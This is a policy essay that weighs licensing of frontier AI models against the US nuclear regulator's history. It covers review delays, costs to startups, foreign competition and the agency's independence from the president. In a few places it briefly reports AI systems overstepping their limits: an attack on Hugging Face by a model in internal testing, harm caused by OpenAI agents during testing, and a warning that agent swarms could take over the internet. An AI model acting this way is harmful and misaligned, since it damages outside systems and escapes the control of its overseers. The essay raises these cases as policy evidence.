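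The wait for permission to build seems to have done the least damage of the three effects. The most expensive delays came after utilities had their construction permits, when regulators changed the requirements for half-built plants. Utilities could not easily resist those changes because they needed a second license to operate. But the NRC can also order changes at plants it has already licensed, so an agency could impose much of the same cost without requiring a license in advance.

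## Whether licensing would stall AI in the same way

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, has long used nuclear power as a warning. In 2023 he told an audience that applying the nuclear era's precautionary thinking to AI would be "another catastrophic mistake", according to Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Thinks Repeating This Nuclear Power Mistake Will Be Catastrophic*. The reporter thought he meant the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He was clearer about power plants in *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), an interview that his firm, a16z, published. He said that President Nixon had wanted 1,000 new reactors and that the creation of the NRC guaranteed nobody would build them.

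Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, objects to the precautionary principle, which holds back a new technology until officials are satisfied that it is safe. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he says the United States has "precautionary-principled" nuclear power out of existence, and compares limits on computing power to the overregulation of reactors. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) cites the writer J. Storrs Hall's argument that regulation "clobbered the learning curve". Companies usually get better at making something by making a lot of it, so rules that limit how much they build also slow their learning.

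The warning is an argument in four steps:

1. Licensing stalled nuclear power.
2. It did so through features that any licensing agency would have.
3. AI would be just as exposed to those features.
4. The lost benefits would exceed the harm averted.

The history of US reactors only partly supports step 1. Changing rules added substantially to the cost of reactors, but weak demand and financing problems probably did more to end new orders. Even if licensing alone had ended them, the conclusion about AI would still depend on the other three steps.

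### Why a safety agency becomes too cautious

Everyone will know who at the NRC approved a reactor that later melts down, but when an official rejects a reactor that would have run safely, a utility may burn coal instead, and nobody will trace the deaths from air pollution back to that decision. Stein writes in *The NRC's Problem Isn't Caution. It's Architecture* that excessive caution has little effect on the agency's experts and mostly harms outsiders.

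The NRC's reading of its mandate made this worse. The Atomic Energy Act says nuclear energy should make the maximum contribution to the general welfare. For decades, according to Stein, the NRC took this to mean little more than preventing accidents. It reasoned that it could not weigh the benefits of nuclear power because Congress had forbidden it to promote the industry. The agency became very good at judging whether a reactor was safe enough but had no way to judge whether a rule did more good than harm. In *TESTIMONY*, given to the House of Representatives, Nordhaus complained that the NRC put eliminating tiny radiation doses ahead of running plants that replace much more dangerous fossil fuels.

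A third problem is that the NRC bills applicants for its staff's time, so an unnecessary hour of review costs the company more than it costs the agency. King, a journalist who has covered nuclear regulation since the AEC era, describes a dozen NRC staff attending a meeting that needed fewer than half of them. He cites an industry estimate that licensing a new reactor could cost $1 billion, twice what NuScale says it spent on its application.

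The regulatory ratchet is the tendency for safety requirements to be easier to add than to remove. After an accident, officials have strong reasons to write a new rule. An official who later proposes dropping it gets little credit if nothing goes wrong and the blame if something does. Rules can therefore accumulate even if each was reasonable when written. One NRC requirement has a ratchet built in. Plants must keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" even when the doses are already below the legal limit, so they have to do more as protection gets cheaper.

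Stein also describes a problem with how commissioners vote. The NRC has five seats and needs three commissioners for a quorum. When only three seats are filled, any one commissioner can block a decision indefinitely by not voting, without having to explain a dissent. He reports that votes have taken much longer since about 2016 and the commission now meets its own time goals in only a small minority of cases.

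This evidence explains slow decisions better than it explains the decline of nuclear power. The voting delays that Stein measured came four decades after utilities stopped ordering reactors. A preference for caution also doesn't explain why the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running in 2001. The agency may be too strict with companies that want to build and too lenient with plants that already have customers.

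### What a better law could change

Congress tried to correct the NRC's mandate in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 by telling the agency to consider the benefits of nuclear energy and the efficiency of its own work. Stein reports that the agency's lawyers still argued it lacked the authority to weigh benefits in its decisions, and that the commissioners had to vote to change the mission statement. He considers this the most important reform available but admits that it did not immediately speed up licensing, because the staff had no method for weighing benefits.

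His solution is for the agency to reject any proposal that fails a safety standard, then openly compare the costs, benefits and predictability of the rest, with commissioners explaining where they disagree. For AI, an agency might refuse any model whose safeguards fail a set test, then choose the least burdensome way to monitor the models that pass. This would prevent some over-caution about models that pass. It wouldn't help if the agency set the safety standard too high, and AI examiners don't yet have good enough tests to know where to set it.

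The other features are easier to change:

- Congress could pay for reviews from taxes, or make part of the fee depend on meeting a deadline. The FDA has charged drug companies under an agreement with review deadlines since 1992, and its reviews became faster.
- A law could require commissioners to vote by a fixed date, or give the decision to one administrator.
- AI safety rules could expire after two or three years unless the agency renewed them with fresh evidence. The NRC has a weaker protection, which generally requires it to show that a new demand on an existing plant would substantially improve safety and justify its cost. That test doesn't apply when the agency considers the change necessary for adequate protection.

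People blame officials more for accidents than for lost benefits, and no statute can change that. But the imbalance may be smaller for AI than it was for reactors. When a reactor isn't built, people don't notice the loss because they still get electricity from other sources. Customers know when a company has a better model that they can't use, and they can see people in other countries using it. They would complain, and so would the company's investors. So step 2 of the warning is partly right. A badly designed AI agency would probably repeat the NRC's mistakes, but several of those mistakes came from choices that Congress doesn't have to make again.

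### How much of a model's life a review would take

New NRC rules, known as Part 53, aim to complete reviews in 18 months or less, according to RealClearWire's *Is America on the Verge of a Nuclear Renaissance?* (2026). The staff's review of TerraPower's reactor at Kemmerer took about that long. If the reactor runs for 60 years, 18 months is

1.5 ÷ 60 = 2.5%

of its working life. If an AI company replaces its best model every six months, the same review would last three times as long as the model's commercial life. Even a 30-day review would take up about a sixth of it.

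These percentages can mislead because the company's next model would have to wait too. Suppose the company would normally release models in months 0, 6 and 12. With a one-month review, they come out in months 1, 7 and 13, and each still has six months on the market. Customers get each model one month late, but the delay doesn't grow from one release to the next.

The gap does grow if each model must be approved before the company can start on the next one. This could happen if the license also covered internal use, because companies increasingly use their newest models to help build their successors. A one-month review would then lengthen the cycle from six months to seven.

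| Length of review | How far behind customers are if development continues | New models in five years if each has to wait for approval of the last |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not behind | 10 |
| 1 month | 1 month | 8.6 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6.7 |
| 18 months | 18 months, or three models | 2.5 |

Only an 18-month review that also held up development would produce anything like the stagnation of nuclear power. A one-month review would slow AI by about 14% at most. Supporters of licensing still face a difficult choice about internal use. The attack on Hugging Face came from a model in internal testing, which is a good reason to cover internal use, but the table shows that delays there do the most damage. An agency could reduce the damage by approving a company's containment and monitoring once, then letting the company test a series of models under the same conditions.

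Lorica (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. He is cautious about new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, but he considers short delays to finish safety tests a reasonable compromise. He is less convinced by proposals that a model spend three to nine months in public use before its developer can use it for research.

A 30-day limit might be hard to keep. Mondaq reports that the White House considered 90 days for its voluntary review before settling on up to 30. Those 30 days come before a company shares the model with trusted partners, and Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the public usually gets a model only after the partners do, so the full delay can be longer. A laboratory trial of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon would take longer still.

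On the other hand, regulators can shorten review times. An NRC official said in June that AI tools were cutting months off reactor reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). An AI agency could automate many of its tests and start them before training was finished. It would need experienced staff from the beginning. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, argues that a government needs so long to build this expertise that it can't wait until the danger is certain.

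A deadline also matters less if nobody knows what a company has to prove. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the White House's supposedly voluntary program had become a licensing system within weeks. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI had apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. According to the essay, even the administration didn't know what safety standard would satisfy it. The restriction on GPT-5.6 did not last long, since one version was on the market by the time of the July attack. But unpredictable demands were among the worst features of nuclear regulation, and here they arose without a licensing law. A statute with published tests and a deadline could be easier on developers than informal pressure from the White House.

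### Where AI is less exposed than reactors

The most expensive nuclear delays came from rules that changed during construction. Training a model takes weeks or months, so there is much less time for the rules to change. If they do change, the developer can often train the model further instead of starting again.

An AI company waiting for approval can also use its computers to run its previous model for customers, or rent them out, whereas a utility can't use an unfinished reactor. The delay still costs money because chips lose value quickly and a competitor may get ahead. But demand for AI is growing fast, while many utilities in the 1970s abandoned reactors because they no longer needed the electricity.

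A regulator is more likely to refuse a license outright for AI than for nuclear power, because a developer may have no way to prove that a highly capable model is safe. A refusal would be worse for the developer than an 18-month wait. The strongest part of step 3 of the warning is the concern that developers could face a standard nobody can meet, and the weakest is the assumption that AI would repeat the cost overruns of nuclear construction.

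### What a review would cost a new company

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, makes the usual economic objection to licensing, that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of an approval process but a startup may not be able to. He also expects licensed companies to make their models more alike in order to meet the requirements, which would leave customers with less choice.

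How heavy the burden would be depends on who needs a license. Suppose the rule covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as in California and New York. Suppose also that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. The cheapest training run that needs a license would then take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

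and cost about $139 million. A $5 million review would add 4% to that, which is unlikely to deter anybody who can raise the money for the training. A $100 million review would add 72%. A review as expensive as NuScale's $500 million application would cost more than three times as much as the training. For a company that spends $10 billion on a model, the same three reviews would add 0.05%, 1% and 5%.

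A startup that stays below the threshold pays nothing. But as chips get cheaper, smaller companies will be able to cross it. If computing costs fall by half, the cheapest training run above the threshold will cost about $70 million, and the $5 million review will add 7%. Congress would have to raise the threshold, charge small companies less or pay for their reviews. Raising the threshold is difficult because cheaper computing also lets more companies build models with dangerous abilities.

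NuScale could hope to build many reactors from one certified design over several decades. An AI company can sell an approved model to millions of people at once, but it has to recover the cost of approval within months. That would be harder if each change also needed approval. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* observes that companies update their AI systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be out of date before they were complete. A rule like the NRC's section 50.59 would answer much of this objection if it let developers make minor updates without prior approval.

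Lyons also thinks approval is unnecessary because companies have commercial reasons to be careful. He cites Anthropic's decision in April to withhold its Mythos model from the public and give selected companies access so that they could strengthen their defenses. That was a responsible decision, but one company's restraint is weak evidence of what its competitors will do. The decision also concerned a release, and AI can cause harm during testing too, as OpenAI's agents did two months after Lyons wrote.

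### When customers turn to foreign models

King reports that some companies developing small reactors talked about licensing them first in China or South Korea, in search of a friendlier regulator. A business in Ohio can't get electricity from a reactor in South Korea, but it can download a Chinese AI model in an afternoon.

Many American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation, which found that price, easy customization and performance close to the frontier were driving the models' use (House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that DoorDash had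 deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Airbnb's models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its Chinese models, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

No licensing law caused this, since the companies chose Chinese models when American developers needed no federal permission. The committees concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers wanted. Airbnb doesn't need the most capable model to answer guests' questions, so a license limited to a handful of frontier models would have little effect on its choice. A broader license that raised the cost of smaller American models could make the problem worse, and DoorDash's estimate suggests that some customers would be slow to come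 back.

The argument is stronger at the frontier. The committees cite an American developer's finding that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That was in September, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. If Chinese developers are generally five months behind, a one-month review would leave American companies four months ahead, but with an 18-month review, Americans could download a Chinese equivalent more than a year before they could buy the approved American model. The five-month estimate rests on a single comparison in one field, made by a competitor and cited by politicians who want to promote American models, but it suggests that a long review of models' hacking ability would be self-defeating.

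Law & Liberty, a conservative magazine, argues that licensing would discourage American AI companies and so increase the risk that hostile countries gain a military advantage. If the review covered only public release, the government could reduce this risk by letting the armed forces use a model while it was under review.

A delay might also slow foreign competitors somewhat. The committees report federal findings that leading Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and copy their abilities. They can't collect output from a model that isn't yet available. This effect wouldn't last long, since developers in China also do original work, but an American delay would let them catch up by less than its full length.

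### Coal and the benefits people lose

Step 4 of the warning has its best nuclear evidence in air pollution. In *The Lancet* in 2007, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 24.5 deaths from air pollution for each terawatt-hour of electricity, with a range from 6 to 98. Their estimate for nuclear power was about 0.05. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so using coal instead would cause about

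7.9 × 24.5 ≈ 190 deaths a year

or between roughly 50 and 770 with their range. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths worldwide since 1971.

If licensing stopped just 20 reactors that would each have replaced coal for 40 years, about 150,000 more people would have died as a result. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments predicted that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, though other estimates are much higher. Nobody knows how many reactors licensing stopped or how many accidents it prevented, and many of the cancelled plants would not have replaced coal, because utilities no longer needed them. Even so, a safety rule can cause more deaths than it prevents if it pushes customers toward something more dangerous.

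AI has no exact equivalent of coal. If a regulator holds back a new model, most people will keep using the old one, which isn't more dangerous. The loss is whatever the new model would have done better. The Cato Institute's examples are self-driving cars, health care and defenses against cyberattacks. These losses could be large, but much of the benefit would only be delayed. The closest equivalent to coal is an unapproved foreign model with weak safeguards, if delay at home leads people to use it.

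Cato also calls the losses from strangling AI "incalculable". If they are, Cato can't use them to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, just as an infinite harm can't show the opposite. Thierer is more precise and accepts precaution when harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". But an improbable harm can be worth preventing. Few people would board an aircraft that had a 1% chance of crashing, yet Thierer's test, read strictly, would allow the flight because a crash isn't highly probable.

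Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, discussed the trade-off in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). He was replying to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had used the opponents of nuclear power as a warning to people who want to stop AI. Alexander agreed that those opponents had done great harm. But he argued that a civilization should never stake everything on one bet, even at good odds. The Kelly criterion, a rule for repeated gambling, says what fraction of your money to bet:

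f = p − (1 − p)/b

Here p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked. If you have a 60% chance of doubling your stake, you should bet 0.6 − 0.4 = 20% of your money. If you bet all of it ten times in a row, you have a 0.6% chance of having anything left.

A country can survive a bad reactor accident, so by this reasoning nuclear power was a good bet. AI might be different if it could kill everyone. This is a good answer to the claim that the nuclear example settles whether to license AI, but it applies only to harms a civilization can't recover from, and people disagree about whether AI poses one. It also doesn't show that licensing would prevent such a disaster.

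Too little safety can also stall a technology. After the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close its remaining reactors. In a Just Security article, the national security think tank CNAS (2025) says that shutting all 17 plants left Germany more dependent on Russian fossil fuels. CNAS also warns that a single large AI disaster could destroy public trust and hold back innovation. Opponents of licensing who care about AI's benefits should therefore also consider the risk of a backlash.

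### How far premise 5 holds

Premise 5 of the case for licensing says that delay costs less than the harm it averts. Suppose each new model is worth $1 billion a month more to its users than the last one. A one-month review then costs them $1 billion. In the earlier illustration, a license averts a quarter of the expected harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the delay is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above

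$1 billion ÷ $250 billion = 1 in 250

for each model. A three-month review requires a chance above about 1 in 80, and an 18-month review about 1 in 14. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the license justifies a delay of about a week. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the case weakens as reviews get longer. A larger catastrophe would justify a longer wait, and a license that prevented less of the danger would justify a shorter one.

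The calculation assumes that delay only does harm, and several people who run AI companies no longer believe that. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he wrote that the industry should pace its progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). If researchers and defenders use the extra time well, a month's delay may do more good than harm. These executives have a commercial interest in rules that their competitors would struggle to meet, but slowing down would also cost their own companies money.

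Amodei wants companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly, but a license to release models wouldn't achieve that, because a company waiting for permission to release one model could keep building the next. To slow that work, a license would have to cover development, where delays build up from one model to the next. Whether those delays are a reason for or against such a license depends mainly on how dangerous the next models will be.

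For licenses that cover only release, premise 5 is plausible if the agency reviews only a few of the most capable models, publishes its tests and finishes within about a month. The premise is hard to defend if reviews take as long as the NRC's. By the time the agency approved a model, its developer would normally have replaced it three times, and foreign companies would probably have released an equally good model for free.

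## Whether a licensing agency can stay independent and be reformed

A slow licensing agency would do less harm if elected officials could speed it up later. Since 2024, Congress and President Trump have both pushed the NRC to license reactors faster, and it has. But the White House has also taken much closer control of the agency, and some supporters of faster reviews now worry about its independence.

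### Independence from companies and from the president

An agency is independent of its industry if companies can't use jobs, money or political influence to get the decisions they want. It is independent of the president if he can't get the decisions he wants by threatening to fire the people who make them.

An agency can be independent of the president without being independent of the industry it regulates. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. The column blames regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the officials who are supposed to regulate them. The law protected the board's members from dismissal over policy, but not from the airlines' influence. The market opened up only after President Carter appointed the economist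 Alfred Kahn, a critic of the board's rules, to lead it in 1977.

Presidential control ended the airlines' hold on that board, but it can also give companies influence over an agency. Leaders of several nuclear companies saw drafts of Trump's 2025 nuclear orders and could suggest edits, according to documents reviewed by ProPublica. Splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 separated safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, but a president who wants more reactors can still pressure the safety agency.

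### How Congress and the president changed the NRC

The ADVANCE Act became law in July 2024 after passing the House by 393 to 13 and the Senate by 88 to 2. It requires the NRC to work efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. In January 2025, the agency adopted a new mission statement, which says it protects the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. The act also made it easier for the NRC to hire experts and lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors. Longstreth and colleagues report that these developers paid $148 per hour of staff time in 2025, less than half the usual rate.

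Part 53 is a third licensing route, alongside the two-step license and the combined license. It is meant for any type of reactor, not just water-cooled ones, and it lets a company rely more on estimates of how likely accidents are. Congress ordered the rule in a law that took effect in early 2019. The NRC finalized it in March 2026, 21 months ahead of the legal deadline but seven years after the law took effect. The National Academy of Sciences had already pointed out in 1992 that the NRC's rules were a poor fit for reactors with passive safety systems.

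On May 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which contains two 18-month limits. The first gave the NRC until November 23, 2026, to finish rewriting all its regulations. The second requires the agency to set itself an 18-month deadline for deciding whether a company may build and run a new reactor. Caps on fees would enforce the licensing deadline, so the agency couldn't keep billing for a review that ran late.

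The order also directs the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction has begun. This may matter more than the deadlines, since changes to half-built plants caused the most expensive delays of the 1970s and 1980s.

The rewrite has gone more slowly than planned. In March NRC officials said they would meet the November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By late May the agency had finalized five of 27 planned rules (NRC, 2026). On September 11 it was still proposing a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations, leaving about ten weeks for public comment, revisions and a second White House review.

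### Control from the White House

On June 13, 2025, President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner and former chair. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, and the law allowed it only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A White House spokesperson said that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction."

Another order made the NRC submit its rules to the White House office that reviews regulations. Longstreth and colleagues explain that the agency can therefore no longer publish early drafts and revise them after hearing from companies and the public. People now usually get about 30 days to comment on a finished proposal. The review can also cause delays. One minor rule, on credit ratings, had been under White House review for 358 days by September 1, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group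 that supports nuclear power.

Many of the NRC's experts have left. ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals between January 2025 and February 2026. In congressional testimony cited by Geiger, a commissioner said the agency lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 employees during 2025. By either count, about one employee in six left in little more than a year. Departures were especially heavy among safety staff and people with at least ten years' experience.

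The most serious charge comes from *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* (Camacho and Behr, 2025). DOGE was the cost-cutting team set up under Elon Musk. Three anonymous sources said that Adam Blake, a DOGE representative at the NRC, told the agency's leaders in May 2025 to expect to approve any reactor that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. Two of the three remembered him saying "rubber stamp". Neither Blake nor the White House responded to requests for comment.

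ProPublica later found a similar attitude in records of a meeting where Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer who had also come from DOGE, told colleagues to assume the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". His remark doesn't show that the agency obeyed.

Under the NRC's final rule, companies may use data from the two departments' test reactors, but they must still show that they meet the NRC's own requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). They must also identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. But a reviewer who feared for her job might still hesitate to ask hard questions about a reactor that the Energy Department had approved.

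In July 2026 the NRC also proposed to keep an assumption that Trump's order says lacks a sound scientific basis. Its radiation rules assume that any dose, however small, carries a risk of cancer proportional to its size. The proposal would, however, relax the requirement to reduce doses that are already below the legal limit.

### The reformers' defense and the critics' reply

Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, spent more than 20 years at the NRC and once worked as a resident inspector. He argues that the agency is matching its rules to the actual risks. "Enabling is not a shortcut, it's not a compromise," he told a nuclear industry conference.

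The reformers can point to faster reviews. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor early and 11% under budget. It renewed the license of the Robinson plant in South Carolina in less than 12 months, its fastest such review. Longstreth and colleagues cite early data showing that a new approach cut 40% from the schedules for deciding whether an existing plant may raise its power output.

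Some of this progress began before Executive Order 14300, though. Burns, Ahn and colleagues (2025) note in *Trump is Gutting the NRC. Nuclear Deployment Will Face the Consequences* that TerraPower's review was already months ahead of schedule in February 2025, three months before Trump signed the order. The workshops on power increases had begun in 2024.

Burns, a former NRC chair, and his coauthors want more reactors. They argue that foreign customers trust American designs partly because an independent agency has examined them, and that investors dislike a regulator whose decisions could change with the president. They also think it makes little sense to lose expert staff just as applications increase. Scott Morris, formerly the NRC's second-ranking career operations official, voted for Trump twice and supports loosening the rules, but he told ProPublica that political appointees now have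 dangerous influence over decisions.

Nobody can yet tell whether the changes have made reactors less safe. If all 94 US reactors exactly met the NRC's core damage benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of at least one accident in five years would be

1 − e^(−94 × 5 / 10,000) ≈ 4.6%

If the reforms doubled the risk at every plant, the chance of an accident within five years would rise to about 9%, so five years without one would be likely either way. An AI agency might learn sooner whether its reforms had increased risk, because AI agents misbehave often enough for it to track the number of incidents. But a low number of small incidents wouldn't rule out a rare catastrophe.

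The NRC's recent history shows that politicians can speed up an over-cautious agency, but not that they can do so quickly or will know when to stop. Part 53 came 34 years after the National Academy's warning, whereas an AI company may replace its best model every six months.

### What the Supreme Court decided

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without accusing them of misconduct. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Congress can't stop the president from firing FTC commissioners at will. The FTC writes binding rules and enforces them against companies, and the Court considers this executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress limit such firings.

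The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but a commission that licensed AI models would exercise similar power. On the same day, the Court upheld job protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which an AI agency would lack. Sunstein therefore thinks Congress probably could not create an independent AI commission, though he doesn't rule it out. He suggests that the president could publicly promise not to fire its members without good cause, but no court could enforce the promise.

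Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, argues that the public distrusts decisions that politicians control. AI licensing would be especially open to suspicion because so few companies would need a license. If the agency approved a model from one of the president's donors, or refused one from a company that had criticized him, many people would suspect political motives even if the examiners had good reasons.

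Congress can still limit the president's influence over a commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) mentions Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes. If an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to act, the president's three couldn't act alone. Firing the other two wouldn't help, because only three votes would remain.

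Such a deadlock would delay companies under a licensing law, but under a law like the FRONTIER Act it would keep the commission from stopping a dangerous model. A four-vote rule therefore protects the public better when companies need permission first, though the rule would also make long delays more likely.

Congress would also find it hard to take power back from an AI agency. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto a bill reducing his control over regulation, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Lawmakers should therefore consider whether they would trust future presidents with a licensing power, as well as the current one.

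One possible solution is to separate testing from licensing. The Court left room to protect officials who exercise no executive power. A body that only tested models and published the results might qualify, while an agency answerable to the president decided on licenses. Judges might reject this arrangement if the tests were mandatory. If they accepted it, a president could still overrule the testers, but only in public.

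### Who would work there and who would write the rules

The NRC can recruit from universities, national laboratories, the Navy and dozens of plants, but few people outside a handful of companies have trained a frontier model. The main federal pay scale stops at around $200,000 a year, and those companies pay senior researchers several times as much. An AI agency would need special pay rates, the freedom to hire quickly, and leaders who want to use those powers. The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC more freedom to hire, yet the agency hired fewer than 60 people in the first year of Trump's second term, compared with nearly 350 the year before.

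The agency would probably recruit many of its examiners from the companies they would examine, and some would hope to return. This revolving door brings in knowledge as well as bias, and the NRC has both. Three of its five commissioners have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975, according to Geiger. One of the three, Nieh, also has long experience as a regulator.

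Examiners hired from AI companies may have a larger financial stake in their old employers than nuclear examiners do, because AI companies often pay partly in shares. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so a new examiner might have to sell her shares or stay out of reviews of the company she knows best. Congress could also bar examiners from joining a company they had reviewed until a year or two after they leave the agency. A long ban would discourage good applicants, who could earn more elsewhere.

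Critics with different political views already accuse AI companies of writing their own rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. The libertarian magazine Reason calls AI regulation self-serving in the title of its article *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026).

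The charge can mean that companies want strict rules to keep out competitors, or that they want weak rules for themselves. Sam Altman's 2023 call for licensing could fit the first meaning. Anthropic's leaked bill, which puts a heavy burden of proof on the government, fits the second better. Companies know the technology, so lawmakers should hear from them. But the public should be able to see the companies' proposals before Congress adopts them, without relying on a leak.

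*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that Congress should create a new expert agency instead of patching together laws written for other industries. A new agency could hire staff suited to the work and begin with modern rules. But it would start without the experienced staff and established habits that may have helped the NRC resist some pressure.

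### Four remedies compared

Some remedies for company influence leave an agency more exposed to the president, or the other way round.

| Remedy | Effect on company influence | Effect on presidential control | Experience at the NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board with several members | Companies have to win over a majority | Little protection if the president can fire members | After Hanson's firing and a resignation, it had only the three members it needs to act |
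| Fees paid by the industry | The budget depends on the companies being regulated | Some protection, but only if the agency controls the money | Fees have paid for most of the budget since the 1990s but didn't prevent the staff losses |
| A duty to weigh costs and benefits | Favors are easier to spot, though companies supply much of the data | Courts can check the reasoning, but the White House can press for different numbers | The agency must now consider the benefits of nuclear power |
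| Expiry dates for rules | Companies can lobby for a rule to lapse | A president can end a rule by having the agency do nothing | Public objections saved a rule on aircraft crashes |

Fees are harder to design for AI than for reactors because so few companies would pay them. If six companies each paid a sixth of the budget, the agency might hesitate to put any of them out of business because it would lose that share of its funding. Funding from taxes avoids this problem but leaves the agency more dependent on Congress and the president. An annual charge based on a company's computing power would at least give examiners no reason to prolong a review.

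Expiry dates can remove useful rules along with obsolete ones. In December 2025 the NRC planned to let a group of regulations lapse within five years, including one that required designers to show that a new reactor could survive the impact of a large airliner. Nuclear News' *NRC updates* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew that part of the plan after significant objections, although an NRC press release in May still listed the aircraft requirements among those due to expire. Requiring an AI agency to publish its evidence and vote before any rule lapsed could reduce this risk.

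Public advice from outside experts is a protection that is easier to provide, and a president can't remove it as quietly. After the dispute over Fermi 1, Congress required the NRC's predecessor to publish the safety committee's reports on reactors. Trump's order cut the committee's role to the legal minimum, and a rule announced in November 2026 focuses its reviews on new designs and important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Narrower review is sensible for reactors that repeat a familiar design. A similar committee for AI would have fewer familiar cases to skip, because each new frontier model may be able to do things that earlier ones couldn't.
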